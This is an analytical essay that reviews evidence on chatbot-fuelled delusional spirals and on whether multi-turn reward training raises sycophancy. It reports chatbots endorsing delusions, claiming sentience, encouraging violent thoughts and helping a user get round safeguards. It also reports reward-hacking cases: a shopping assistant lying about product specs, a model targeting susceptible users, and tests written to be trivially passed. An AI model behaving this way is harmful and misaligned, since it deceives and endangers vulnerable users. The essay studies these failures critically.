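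Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, first used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*. In May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion controlled by some outside intelligence. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that the replies shifted in "tone and intensity" once he began exploring such topics. ChatGPT told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. It suggested that he abandon his friends and family and change his medications.

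At one point he asked ChatGPT whether he could fly off the 19-storey building he was in if he believed it with every ounce of his soul. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that ChatGPT assured him he would not fall. His delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions.

Torres raised the topic of simulation theory himself, and it is much closer to delusion than pi is. The psychologist Gary Marcus told The New York Times that "if people say strange things to chatbots, weird and unsafe outputs can result". Still, asking about the premise of *The Matrix* is different from claiming to be its hero, and ChatGPT seems to have introduced that second idea by casting Torres as what Tom's Hardware calls a "Chosen One".

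ChatGPT's tone changed when the subject changed, which looks more like a sudden shift than a gradual rise. This fits the finding in *The Assistant Axis* that how far a model departs from its ordinary manner depends largely on the kind of message the user has just sent. The replies would support the per-turn account only if they grew warmer while the subject stayed the same. They may have, since some of the reported replies are very dangerous, but journalists quote the most extreme lines, and a handful of quotations can't show how often ChatGPT wrote such things early or late. The news reports also disagree about how long the exchanges lasted. Raw Story dates the question about simulation theory to the month before its article, while Tom's Hardware describes a "months-long rabbit hole".

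Both spirals began in May 2025, after OpenAI had started to withdraw its most sycophantic version of GPT-4o. That version therefore can't fully explain either of them.

### The logs of 19 users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. DelusionEval and *The Dynamics of Delusion* use largely the same logs. Some of the 19 had also told their stories to journalists, so the logs and the press reports aren't independent evidence.

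Of the messages whose model was known, 81% were from chats with GPT-4o and 11.8% from chats with GPT-5. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period, so its large share doesn't show that it was more dangerous than other models.

The researchers had a language model label every message with up to 28 codes, and human raters checked 20 messages per code. The table shows the share of each participant's chatbot messages that received a given code, averaged over participants. It also shows how many of the flagged messages in the check were confirmed by a majority of the raters.

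| Label on the chatbot's message | Average share | Confirmed by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

More than 70% of chatbot messages showed at least one marker of sycophancy (the figure in the paper's introduction is above 80%). But the markers include restating what the user said, which doesn't necessarily validate it. The 65% of messages labeled as affirmation is closer to validation as defined here. The raters mostly agreed on that label, though some of the affirmation was presumably deserved.

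The 37.5% figure for grand significance needs more caution. Raters confirmed only 4 of 13 flagged messages, and if that rate held across all the logs, the true share would be about 12%. That estimate is also rough, because it rests on 13 messages and the raters often disagreed. Even 12% would be remarkable for a chatbot that people also used for everyday questions.

Sycophancy this common limits how far its rate could have climbed steadily, and the limit depends on the label. A rate that averages 65% and rises in a straight line could go from 30% to 100%, while the rate for grand significance could go from 0% to 75%. These logs could therefore contain a large climb or none. As with Brooks, the labels also don't record how lavish the praise was.

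Moore and colleagues don't report how the frequency of each label changes with message number. They list a dataset of the labels among the paper's contributions, so someone else could compare the early and late parts of the same conversations. Measuring the strength of praise would require new ratings, because the labelling model's score of 0 to 10 for each message measures how well the message fits the label. A modest compliment can fit "positive affirmation" perfectly.

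*The Dynamics of Delusion* offers an indirect hint about whether delusional replies become more common gradually or abruptly. In 48% of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier delusional replies raised the odds of another by no more than 28%, while in 26% they multiplied the odds by more than seven. By the paper's average estimates, replies in the low group followed stretches in which fewer than one reply in sixteen endorsed a delusion, and replies in the high group followed stretches in which more than half did, with recent replies counting most. The logs therefore seem to alternate between ordinary stretches and heavily delusional ones, which looks more like abrupt switching than a gradual rise. However, a person who kept ordinary and delusional topics in separate chats would produce the same figures.

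### Who raised the stakes

Moore and colleagues' short summaries of the logs support different answers. One participant asked the chatbot to list the powers in their body, and it complied. Another came to believe in a way of seeing the future because the chatbot had explained some physics incorrectly. In a case that sounds closer to Brooks's, a participant became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics while the chatbot compared them to geniuses.

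The case closest to a description of rising sycophancy involves a participant who asked a chatbot for mind-blowing insights about mind and reality. The chatbot's answers became increasingly ungrounded and ended in a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. But the participant had asked to be amazed, and a chatbot that was only following that request might have produced the same progression.

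Some of the spirals began as fiction. One participant wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, grew attached to a recurring character, had the chatbot play the part, and developed romantic feelings after it wrote love letters. The chatbot may have played the role faithfully throughout, while its warmth came to mean something different to the user. In such a log, the validation becomes less warranted over time even if the wording hardly changes.

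In the case that is hardest to blame on the user, a participant showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts as evidence against AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the participant that they were in danger for having found something that others wanted to suppress. It resisted the participant's doubts, as ChatGPT at first resisted Brooks's. This again fits self-consistency better than a tendency to agree, because a chatbot that followed its user's lead would have accepted the doubts.

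The logs also contain 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. By the paper's count, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in a sixth. The one-third figure may be too high, because human raters checked 10 messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence and confirmed only 3. Neither figure shows whether such failures became more common later in a conversation.

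### Why romance and long conversations go together

The result that sounds most like escalation concerns romance. Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, preceded remaining conversations more than twice as long as other messages did. For messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the remainder was more than 50% longer. The estimates come from a separate regression for each label:

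log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ · (label present) + β₂ · (fraction of the conversation completed)

At the same fraction of the way through a conversation, the remaining length with the label is e^β₁ times the remaining length without it.

Because the regression controls for how far through the conversation a message falls, as a fraction of its length, this ratio in effect measures whether romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations. At any given fraction, the ratio between two conversations' remaining lengths equals the ratio between their total lengths. Halfway through, for example, a 400-message conversation has 200 messages left and a 40-message conversation has 20. A romantic message at the end of a long chat therefore supports the result as much as one at the beginning.

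A user might have one 400-message companionship chat, in which a steady 10% of messages are romantic, and several 40-message chats about cooking with no romance. On average, ten times as many messages would follow a romantic message as would follow a cooking message, even though romance didn't grow in the companionship chat and nothing suggests that it prolonged the chat. The regression also doesn't adjust for differences between people, so if romantically inclined users tend to write long chats, that would affect the result too. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

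The per-turn account needs the reverse regression, with turn number predicting the amount of validation within one conversation. The existing result bears more directly on cultivation. If romantic replies do keep people talking, choosing among model versions by how long users stay would favour the more romantic ones.

Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as average to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. The average covers all the logs, where most messages have nothing to do with romance, so part of the difference only reflects that romantic messages cluster in romantic chats. The chatbots sent 45,086 romantic messages and the users sent 24,678, so the chatbots weren't just returning affection one message at a time.

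### Carrying a delusion from one chat to the next

The median conversation in these logs had 14 messages, or about seven turns, which would leave little time for a climb that restarts with every chat. Using the earlier numbers, route A reaches 4.9 units by the seventh reply, about half its ceiling, and falls back to 0.91 when the user opens a new chat.

Although the median conversation is short, most of the messages are in the longer ones. The shorter half of the conversations have at most 14 messages each, while the mean across all conversations is 82, so the shorter half can contain at most 9% of all messages. Every participant had at least one conversation of 125 messages or more, and the longest had 5,067. Many conversations were therefore long enough for a mechanism that works only within a conversation to operate.

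It still can't explain how a delusion outlived the chat it began in. Fourteen participants contributed more than one conversation, and twelve of them had their longest in the first half of their history, so many new chats followed it. The obvious explanation is that the user still believed the delusion. A product's memory feature could also have carried it into new chats, but the logs provide little evidence either way because the researchers left out messages hidden from the user, which can include background material that affects the replies.

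Some participants manually carried the chatbot's manner into new conversations. One asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality in spite of its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the participant pasted it into conversation after conversation, revising it along the way. Others devised coded messages to check that a new session still contained "their" chatbot. Starting a new chat with text like that gives the model a sample of its most extravagant style before it writes anything, and under route A or self-consistency the climb can resume from there.

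Comparing the first replies in successive chats could help show which carrier matters. Under route A, without memory or pasted text, these replies should stay at the same level however high each chat climbs. Under route B, the user brings a bolder claim to the next chat. With the earlier numbers, a seven-turn chat that opens at 1.50 units would be followed by one that opens at 2.92. The comparison can't distinguish route B from the possibility that the user's beliefs were growing anyway and the chatbot matched their enthusiasm, which would also make the first replies warmer. The chats compared would also have to be close together in time, because some of the logs cover more than two years and several changes of model.

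Adler recommends that chatbots nudge users to end long sessions and start new ones. A new session starts without the old transcript, which should help if the chatbot's earlier replies are the problem. But it doesn't change the user's belief or remove a ritual message saved in a text file.

### Replies that users throw away

ChatGPT lets users regenerate a reply, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so an exported log can have several branches. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each log, normally the one the user ended up on. A user who regenerates disappointing replies is selecting for validation during the conversation itself.

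The effect could be large. In the earlier example, the model validates with a probability of 54%. If the user regenerates every candid reply once, the reply that remains in the transcript validates 79% of the time, and the next reply builds on this chosen history. Self-consistency alone doesn't raise average validation, but a user who discards candid replies would turn it into a steady upward drift, even if training on approval hadn't rewarded that drift.

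The original exports could show how often these participants regenerated replies. If validation rose only in conversations with many discarded branches, the users' choices would explain the increase better than the reward.

### What nine users remembered

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. The participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive work with the chatbot on a large theory. One described a resource tool that "eventually … turned into some emotional venting". Several came to believe the chatbot was sentient or alive. Some lost sleep or money, and some contacted outsiders or pursued patents.

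The interviewees remembered the chatbot strongly validating them, and some had come to treat it as an intellectual authority. The gradual change they described was mainly in what they used the chatbot for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that personal conversation makes models more agreeable than questions about science or code do. The chatbot may therefore have become more agreeable only because the subjects became more personal.

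Lost sleep may also have made some users' messages stranger, regardless of what the chatbot replied. Interviewees who know how things turned out may remember the beginning as more innocent, or more ominous, than it was. Many of them had also donated their chat logs, and Moore and colleagues report that the two sources agree, which offers some protection against this problem. Because of this overlap, the interviews add more detail to the logs than new cases.

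### How a conversation becomes a case

Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 people based on the 800 million weekly users Santa Clara University cites. Many of them would have been ill without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't show whether chatbots caused the symptoms, and Adler has warned that AI companies prefer to publish analyses that reflect well on them. But it suggests that the reported cases are a small and unusual sample.

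The people in these reports differ considerably. Brooks had no psychiatric history. Alex Taylor, whom police shot and killed in April 2025, had a schizophrenia diagnosis, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. On his last day, ChatGPT first seemed to encourage his anger and then urged him to seek help. The reported cases all involve a long conversation and a bad ending, because cases like these reach journalists and support groups.

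Selecting conversations by how they ended can make validation appear to rise when there is no upward trend. Suppose validation varies at random between 0 and 10, averaging 5, and how a conversation starts doesn't affect how it ends. Someone who collects only the conversations that end at 9 or above will find that, on average, they started at about 5 and rose by more than 4 points. The chatbot has no tendency to escalate, and for every conversation that rose to 9 another fell to 1, but nobody reports the ones that fell.

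A comparison group of conversations similar in length and subject, whose users came to no harm and which were chosen without regard to how they ended, would expose this. Neither the 19 logs nor the nine interviews have one, and the researchers say their codes can also appear in chats without any delusion. An experiment would be better still, but *The Dynamics of Delusion* points out that deliberately drawing vulnerable people into delusions would be unethical.

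The logs also don't record how the models were trained. Adler attributes the problem to product design, the models' tendencies, the way some people talk to them and the support around the product, and no one could tell from Brooks's transcript how much of it came from rewarding one reply at a time. Even if validation rose turn by turn in every log, it might have risen the same way in a model rewarded for whole conversations. Testing this requires changing the reward and comparing the models' replies late in conversations.

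## Does changing the reward change behaviour late in a conversation?

If scoring one reply at a time makes validation climb, scoring whole conversations should make it climb less. Several groups have trained chat models over many turns, but no published study of such training appears to report sycophancy turn by turn. In the most similar experiments, models still exploited their reward when the horizon was longer. A better reward sometimes improved late replies even when the horizon stayed the same.

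### Comparing finished conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, introduced a method called Multi-turn Preference Optimization. The model holds two complete conversations from the same starting point, and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the better one. The algorithm then has to divide the credit among the replies. For a reply y after a history h, it estimates

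Q(h, y) = P(the finished conversation wins) − α · (expected divergence from the starting model, now and at later turns)

Here α sets the penalty for divergence, and a conversation wins if the judge prefers it to one written by the current model. Training makes a reply more likely if its Q is above the average for the replies the model might have written at that point. As an invented example with no penalty, suppose two thirds of the model's replies at turn 3 are warm and lead to conversations that win 45% of the time. The rest are candid and lead to wins 60% of the time. The average is 50%, so training makes the candid replies more likely, even if a rater who saw only the two replies would have picked the warm one.

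Unlike two replies to the same message, finished conversations share only their opening, so a judge can prefer the one that didn't drift.

Shani and colleagues tested the method on a model that taught a topic to a simulated student. Google's Gemini Ultra preferred the new method's conversations to those of a model trained on single turns in 72% of comparisons when the models had 770 million parameters, and in 95% when they had 3 billion. Part of that gain came from the new algorithm. A more conventional method, which trained a reward model on whole conversations, won 55% and 82% of comparisons against single-turn training at those sizes.

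The researchers also tried showing the judge how the conversation continued after each of two replies before it chose between them, while still training on single turns. This worked no better than asking the judge to guess each reply's effect on the conversation. They suggest one reason is that the model changes during training, so continuations written by an earlier version become a poor guide to how the current model's conversations would go.

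None of these tests measured sycophancy. The judge looked for clear, enthusiastic teaching and students who felt comfortable asking questions, and a flattering teacher might also meet those criteria.

### Adding up approval over several turns

Baldo and colleagues came closer to a direct test with their counselling model. In a second experiment, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The same reward model scored each reply, and the average score was used as the reward for all of them. The researchers thought the reward model might now penalise habits such as starting every reply with "Okay", because it was given the model's earlier replies.

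As in single-turn training, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score improved and then fell. The model also developed some of the same habits, such as asking several questions in one reply. Averaging scores over a few turns therefore didn't prevent over-optimisation, but the study did not report validation results by turn.

Four replies are also too few for a good test of route A. With the earlier numbers, the fourth reply would contain 3.17 units of validation under per-turn training and still 2.35 under training on the total of all four scores. Training on the total would give the model little incentive to limit validation when the conversation was about to end.

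*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also compared single-turn and multi-turn training, using the same judges, scoring guide and algorithm for both. It found that training over several turns did not by itself beat single-turn training. Multi-turn training consistently matched or improved on single-turn training only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. However, the comparison also changed who wrote the earlier replies, because the single-turn model practised on real conversations containing another model's replies, while the multi-turn model had to continue from its own.

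Other recent projects optimise over several turns without checking whether sycophancy rises during the conversation. The assistant in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) learned to maximise its average rating from a simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026), which builds simulated users for training agents, states that its measures don't assess effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare. *MICA* (2026) trained models for emotional support with a mixture of immediate and longer-term credit. Giving the longer-term credit more weight made conversations longer but hardly changed scores on single-turn tests. Longer conversations may mean that users are getting better support or that they struggle to stop.

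### A better reward with the same short horizon

Changing the reward can improve late replies even if training still rewards one reply at a time. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) replaced approval with a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The model answers the same question 64 times and each time predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores higher if it is more common than predicted, and accurate predictions also raise the score. Under the paper's assumptions, echoing the user scores lower on average than answering honestly when the group of answers is large enough.

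For the multi-turn version, the researchers adapted the five-turn dialogues of SYCON Bench so that every answer was a choice between two options, then cut them into single-turn training examples. After training, all five small models kept their answers for longer. The average increase ranged from 0.18 to 1.04 replies, out of a maximum of five, and was statistically significant in three models. In one model, a reward for correct answers worked nearly as well as the new scoring rule (0.67 against 0.79 replies).

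These gains don't refute the per-turn account, which attributes sycophancy to approval as well as the short horizon. But they show that better behaviour at turn 5 is not evidence that the horizon has changed. The measure is also narrow, because a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly in two of the three kinds of dialogue. The models may have learned to repeat themselves, since the model's earlier replies in the training examples always held the same position.

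In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin (2026) also changed what the reward measured. The new reward had five parts: resistance to pressure, faithfulness to the evidence, consistency, avoiding agreement for its own sake, and factual correctness. Sycophancy fell on every measure in all five models tested. Baldo and colleagues got a similar benefit by having another model look for bad habits during training and write penalties for them. With single-turn training, their counselling model scored 3.80 on the outside benchmark with these penalties and 3.37 without them.

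### What the judge knows at the end

A conversation-level reward can make sycophancy worse if it sums the user's approval of each reply. Suppose a chatbot receives 0.9 points per reply for honest advice that settles a problem in 10 turns, and 0.7 per reply for reassurance that keeps the user talking for 30 turns. The total is 9 points for advice and 21 for reassurance. Averaging the scores would favour the advice in this example, but it would still reward flattery wherever users rate flattery more highly.

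Commercial incentives can push in the same direction as the total reward. Anderson and colleagues point to retention goals and usage-based pricing, and note that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into a frequent training signal. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, argues that validation sustains engagement. But people who keep using a chatbot don't necessarily approve of how it treats them. Several interviewees called theirs a "yes-man", and one wished it would fight back a little.

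An outcome isn't automatically in the user's interest either. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) lists a resolved issue and a purchase as possible outcomes to reward. In another experiment by Shani and colleagues, a simulated car dealer received a reward for the whole conversation that rose with the price the customer paid.

What a rater knows matters more than when they give the rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. Some customers rated the assistant at the end of the chat, while others first learned whether the chosen product met their requirements. With ratings at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer needed.

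The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people, who dealt with shopping scenarios using replies written in advance:

| | Trained on ratings at the end of the chat | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
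| Share who regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at satisfaction right after the chat would have seen almost no difference. On a separate sycophancy test, training on ratings given at the end of the chat raised the model's score from 68.5% to 70.0%, while training on ratings given after the outcome lowered it to 66.7%. Those changes are small, and the test didn't measure how sycophancy changed across turns.

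This seems to conflict with the result of Farquhar and colleagues, whose loan model learned to cheat when its reward depended on outcomes. But the loan model's text could influence the outcome, whereas no sales pitch could change a television's resolution. For a user with a new theory of physics, a safer outcome score would likewise come from someone who checked the theory without ever seeing the chat. Asking the user whether the theory was right would reward the chatbot for convincing them.

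Rewarding the total can also encourage a model to make later success easier. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to write tests for a program and then the program itself. When the reward counted both steps, the model wrote tests that were trivial to pass. A chatbot trained on total approval might similarly learn to lower its user's standards early in a conversation. Per-turn reward does not encourage this kind of planning.

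### Susceptible users

A model can learn to exploit particular people even when it is trained only on single replies. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot this way on simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs or commit violence. Only 2% of these users would reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

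Ordinary tests missed much of this. The trained model scored about the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even at 75% of the training data. In a booking task, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but started to talk users out of booking.

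Averaging the slope across users could hide the same kind of targeting. If validation rose by 5 points over a conversation for 2% of users and stayed flat for everyone else, the average rise would be 0.1 points. A study of typical users would probably not detect a rise that small, although the reported delusions may involve exactly that 2%.

Williams and colleagues also trained over as many as ten steps, which didn't significantly increase the harm compared with one or two. But training was unstable, and they concluded that their method wasn't good enough at optimising over long horizons, so the result is weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

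### What OpenAI changed in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI updated its deployed GPT-5 model. It worked with more than 170 clinicians and wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it used to train the model and measure its progress. In automated tests, compliance with these guides rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92% for the new one in difficult mental-health conversations, and from 50% to 97% in conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI also redirected some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

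OpenAI reported reliability of over 95% in long conversations among its results on suicide and self-harm, so the figure is weak evidence about flattery. OpenAI also didn't specify whether it measured reliability per reply or per conversation. If it measured per reply and failures are independent, 95% reliability would mean a 92% chance of at least one failure in a conversation with 50 risky messages.

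Every explanation would predict this kind of improvement. If per-turn reward is the cause, training a model not to affirm delusions could outweigh the raters' preference for warmth. If the model is equally sycophantic at every turn, the training would make it less so throughout. If the model tries to stay consistent with its earlier replies, it would have fewer affirming ones to imitate. If safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, practice on hard cases could strengthen them, and if the model follows its user, practice could teach it when to stop. Several changes were also introduced together, so even a clear improvement in late replies couldn't be attributed to any one of them.

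OpenAI's safety summaries of May 2026 changed both what the model reads and how OpenAI trained it, somewhat like the delusion scores that Shimgekar and colleagues gave to chatbots. In tests that spread warning signs over separate conversations, OpenAI found that safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The right extra context can therefore make a model safer. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so training on their approval in those chats would have done little to teach the safer behaviour. OpenAI limited the summaries to acute risks, so they would not flag a chatbot that was slowly talking someone into quitting a job.

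### A decisive experiment

A test of the per-turn account should start before approval training, because models can already be sycophantic by then, and save copies of the model along the way. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at every major stage of training in three open models. After learning from example answers, the models already scored at least 92% of what they would score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The largest later increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in OLMo 3 after a final stage that rewards checkable answers.

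*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that base models rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, whereas every model with later training did. Yang and colleagues had found that base models often did so. Yao and colleagues took account of how firmly a model held its answer, and base models may change weakly held answers for reasons other than deference. A study that compared only a base model with a finished assistant could therefore misrepresent the effect of approval training.

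The experiment would take one model that had learned from example answers but not from approval, and train copies of it in four ways:

| Training | Conversations | Credit for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard per-turn | Excerpts from a dataset | Its own approval score |
| Per-turn on long chats | The model's own chats of 50 turns | Its own approval score |
| Summed approval | The model's own chats of 50 turns | Its own score plus later scores |
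| Outcome | The model's own chats of 50 turns | An independent check of what the user ended up believing |

The two middle rows differ in a single setting, γ, in the formula for the credit given to reply t:

credit(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the approval score at turn t. Setting γ to 0 gives per-turn training, and setting it to 0.9 gives summed approval. The reward model, simulated users and chat length are the same in both cases.

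Approval summed over 50 turns is a noisy training signal, so the model trained on it might seem less sycophantic only because it has learned less. The researchers should therefore compare checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the starting model. They should also make the simulated users as realistic as possible, since users who welcome every compliment would teach all the models to flatter.

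For the main measurement, every copy would answer the same 50 user messages, with the same plan described in the same words at turns 2, 10, 30 and 50. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' SycoDrift test already gives each model the same context and final message so that their answers can be paired. Raters who didn't know the turn number would score validation from 0 to 10. They would also score coldness, as *FIGS* does, because a curt model could otherwise be mistaken for an honest one. Repeating the conversation with neutral replies in place of the copy's own would show how much of any rise in validation depended on its earlier replies.

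| Result for the rise between turns 2 and 50 | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Smaller with summed approval than with per-turn training on the same kind of chats | The short horizon contributes to the climb |
| Equally small in all three copies trained on long chats | The standard copy lacked practice on long chats |
| Small only with the outcome score | What the reward measures matters more than its horizon |
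| Equal in all four copies and the starting model | The rise comes from before approval training |

Fixed messages prevent route B, in which the user's claims grow, so each copy would also need to hold live conversations. Volunteers could discuss harmless ideas, such as a plan for a hobby, and the researchers should report results for the most suggestible people separately.

If scores for single replies have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and vary independently, about 800 scripts per copy would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in the rise. The researchers would also have to repeat each kind of training several times, because with a single run per method, no number of scripts could separate the effect of the reward from that of an unusual run. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each of their configurations once.
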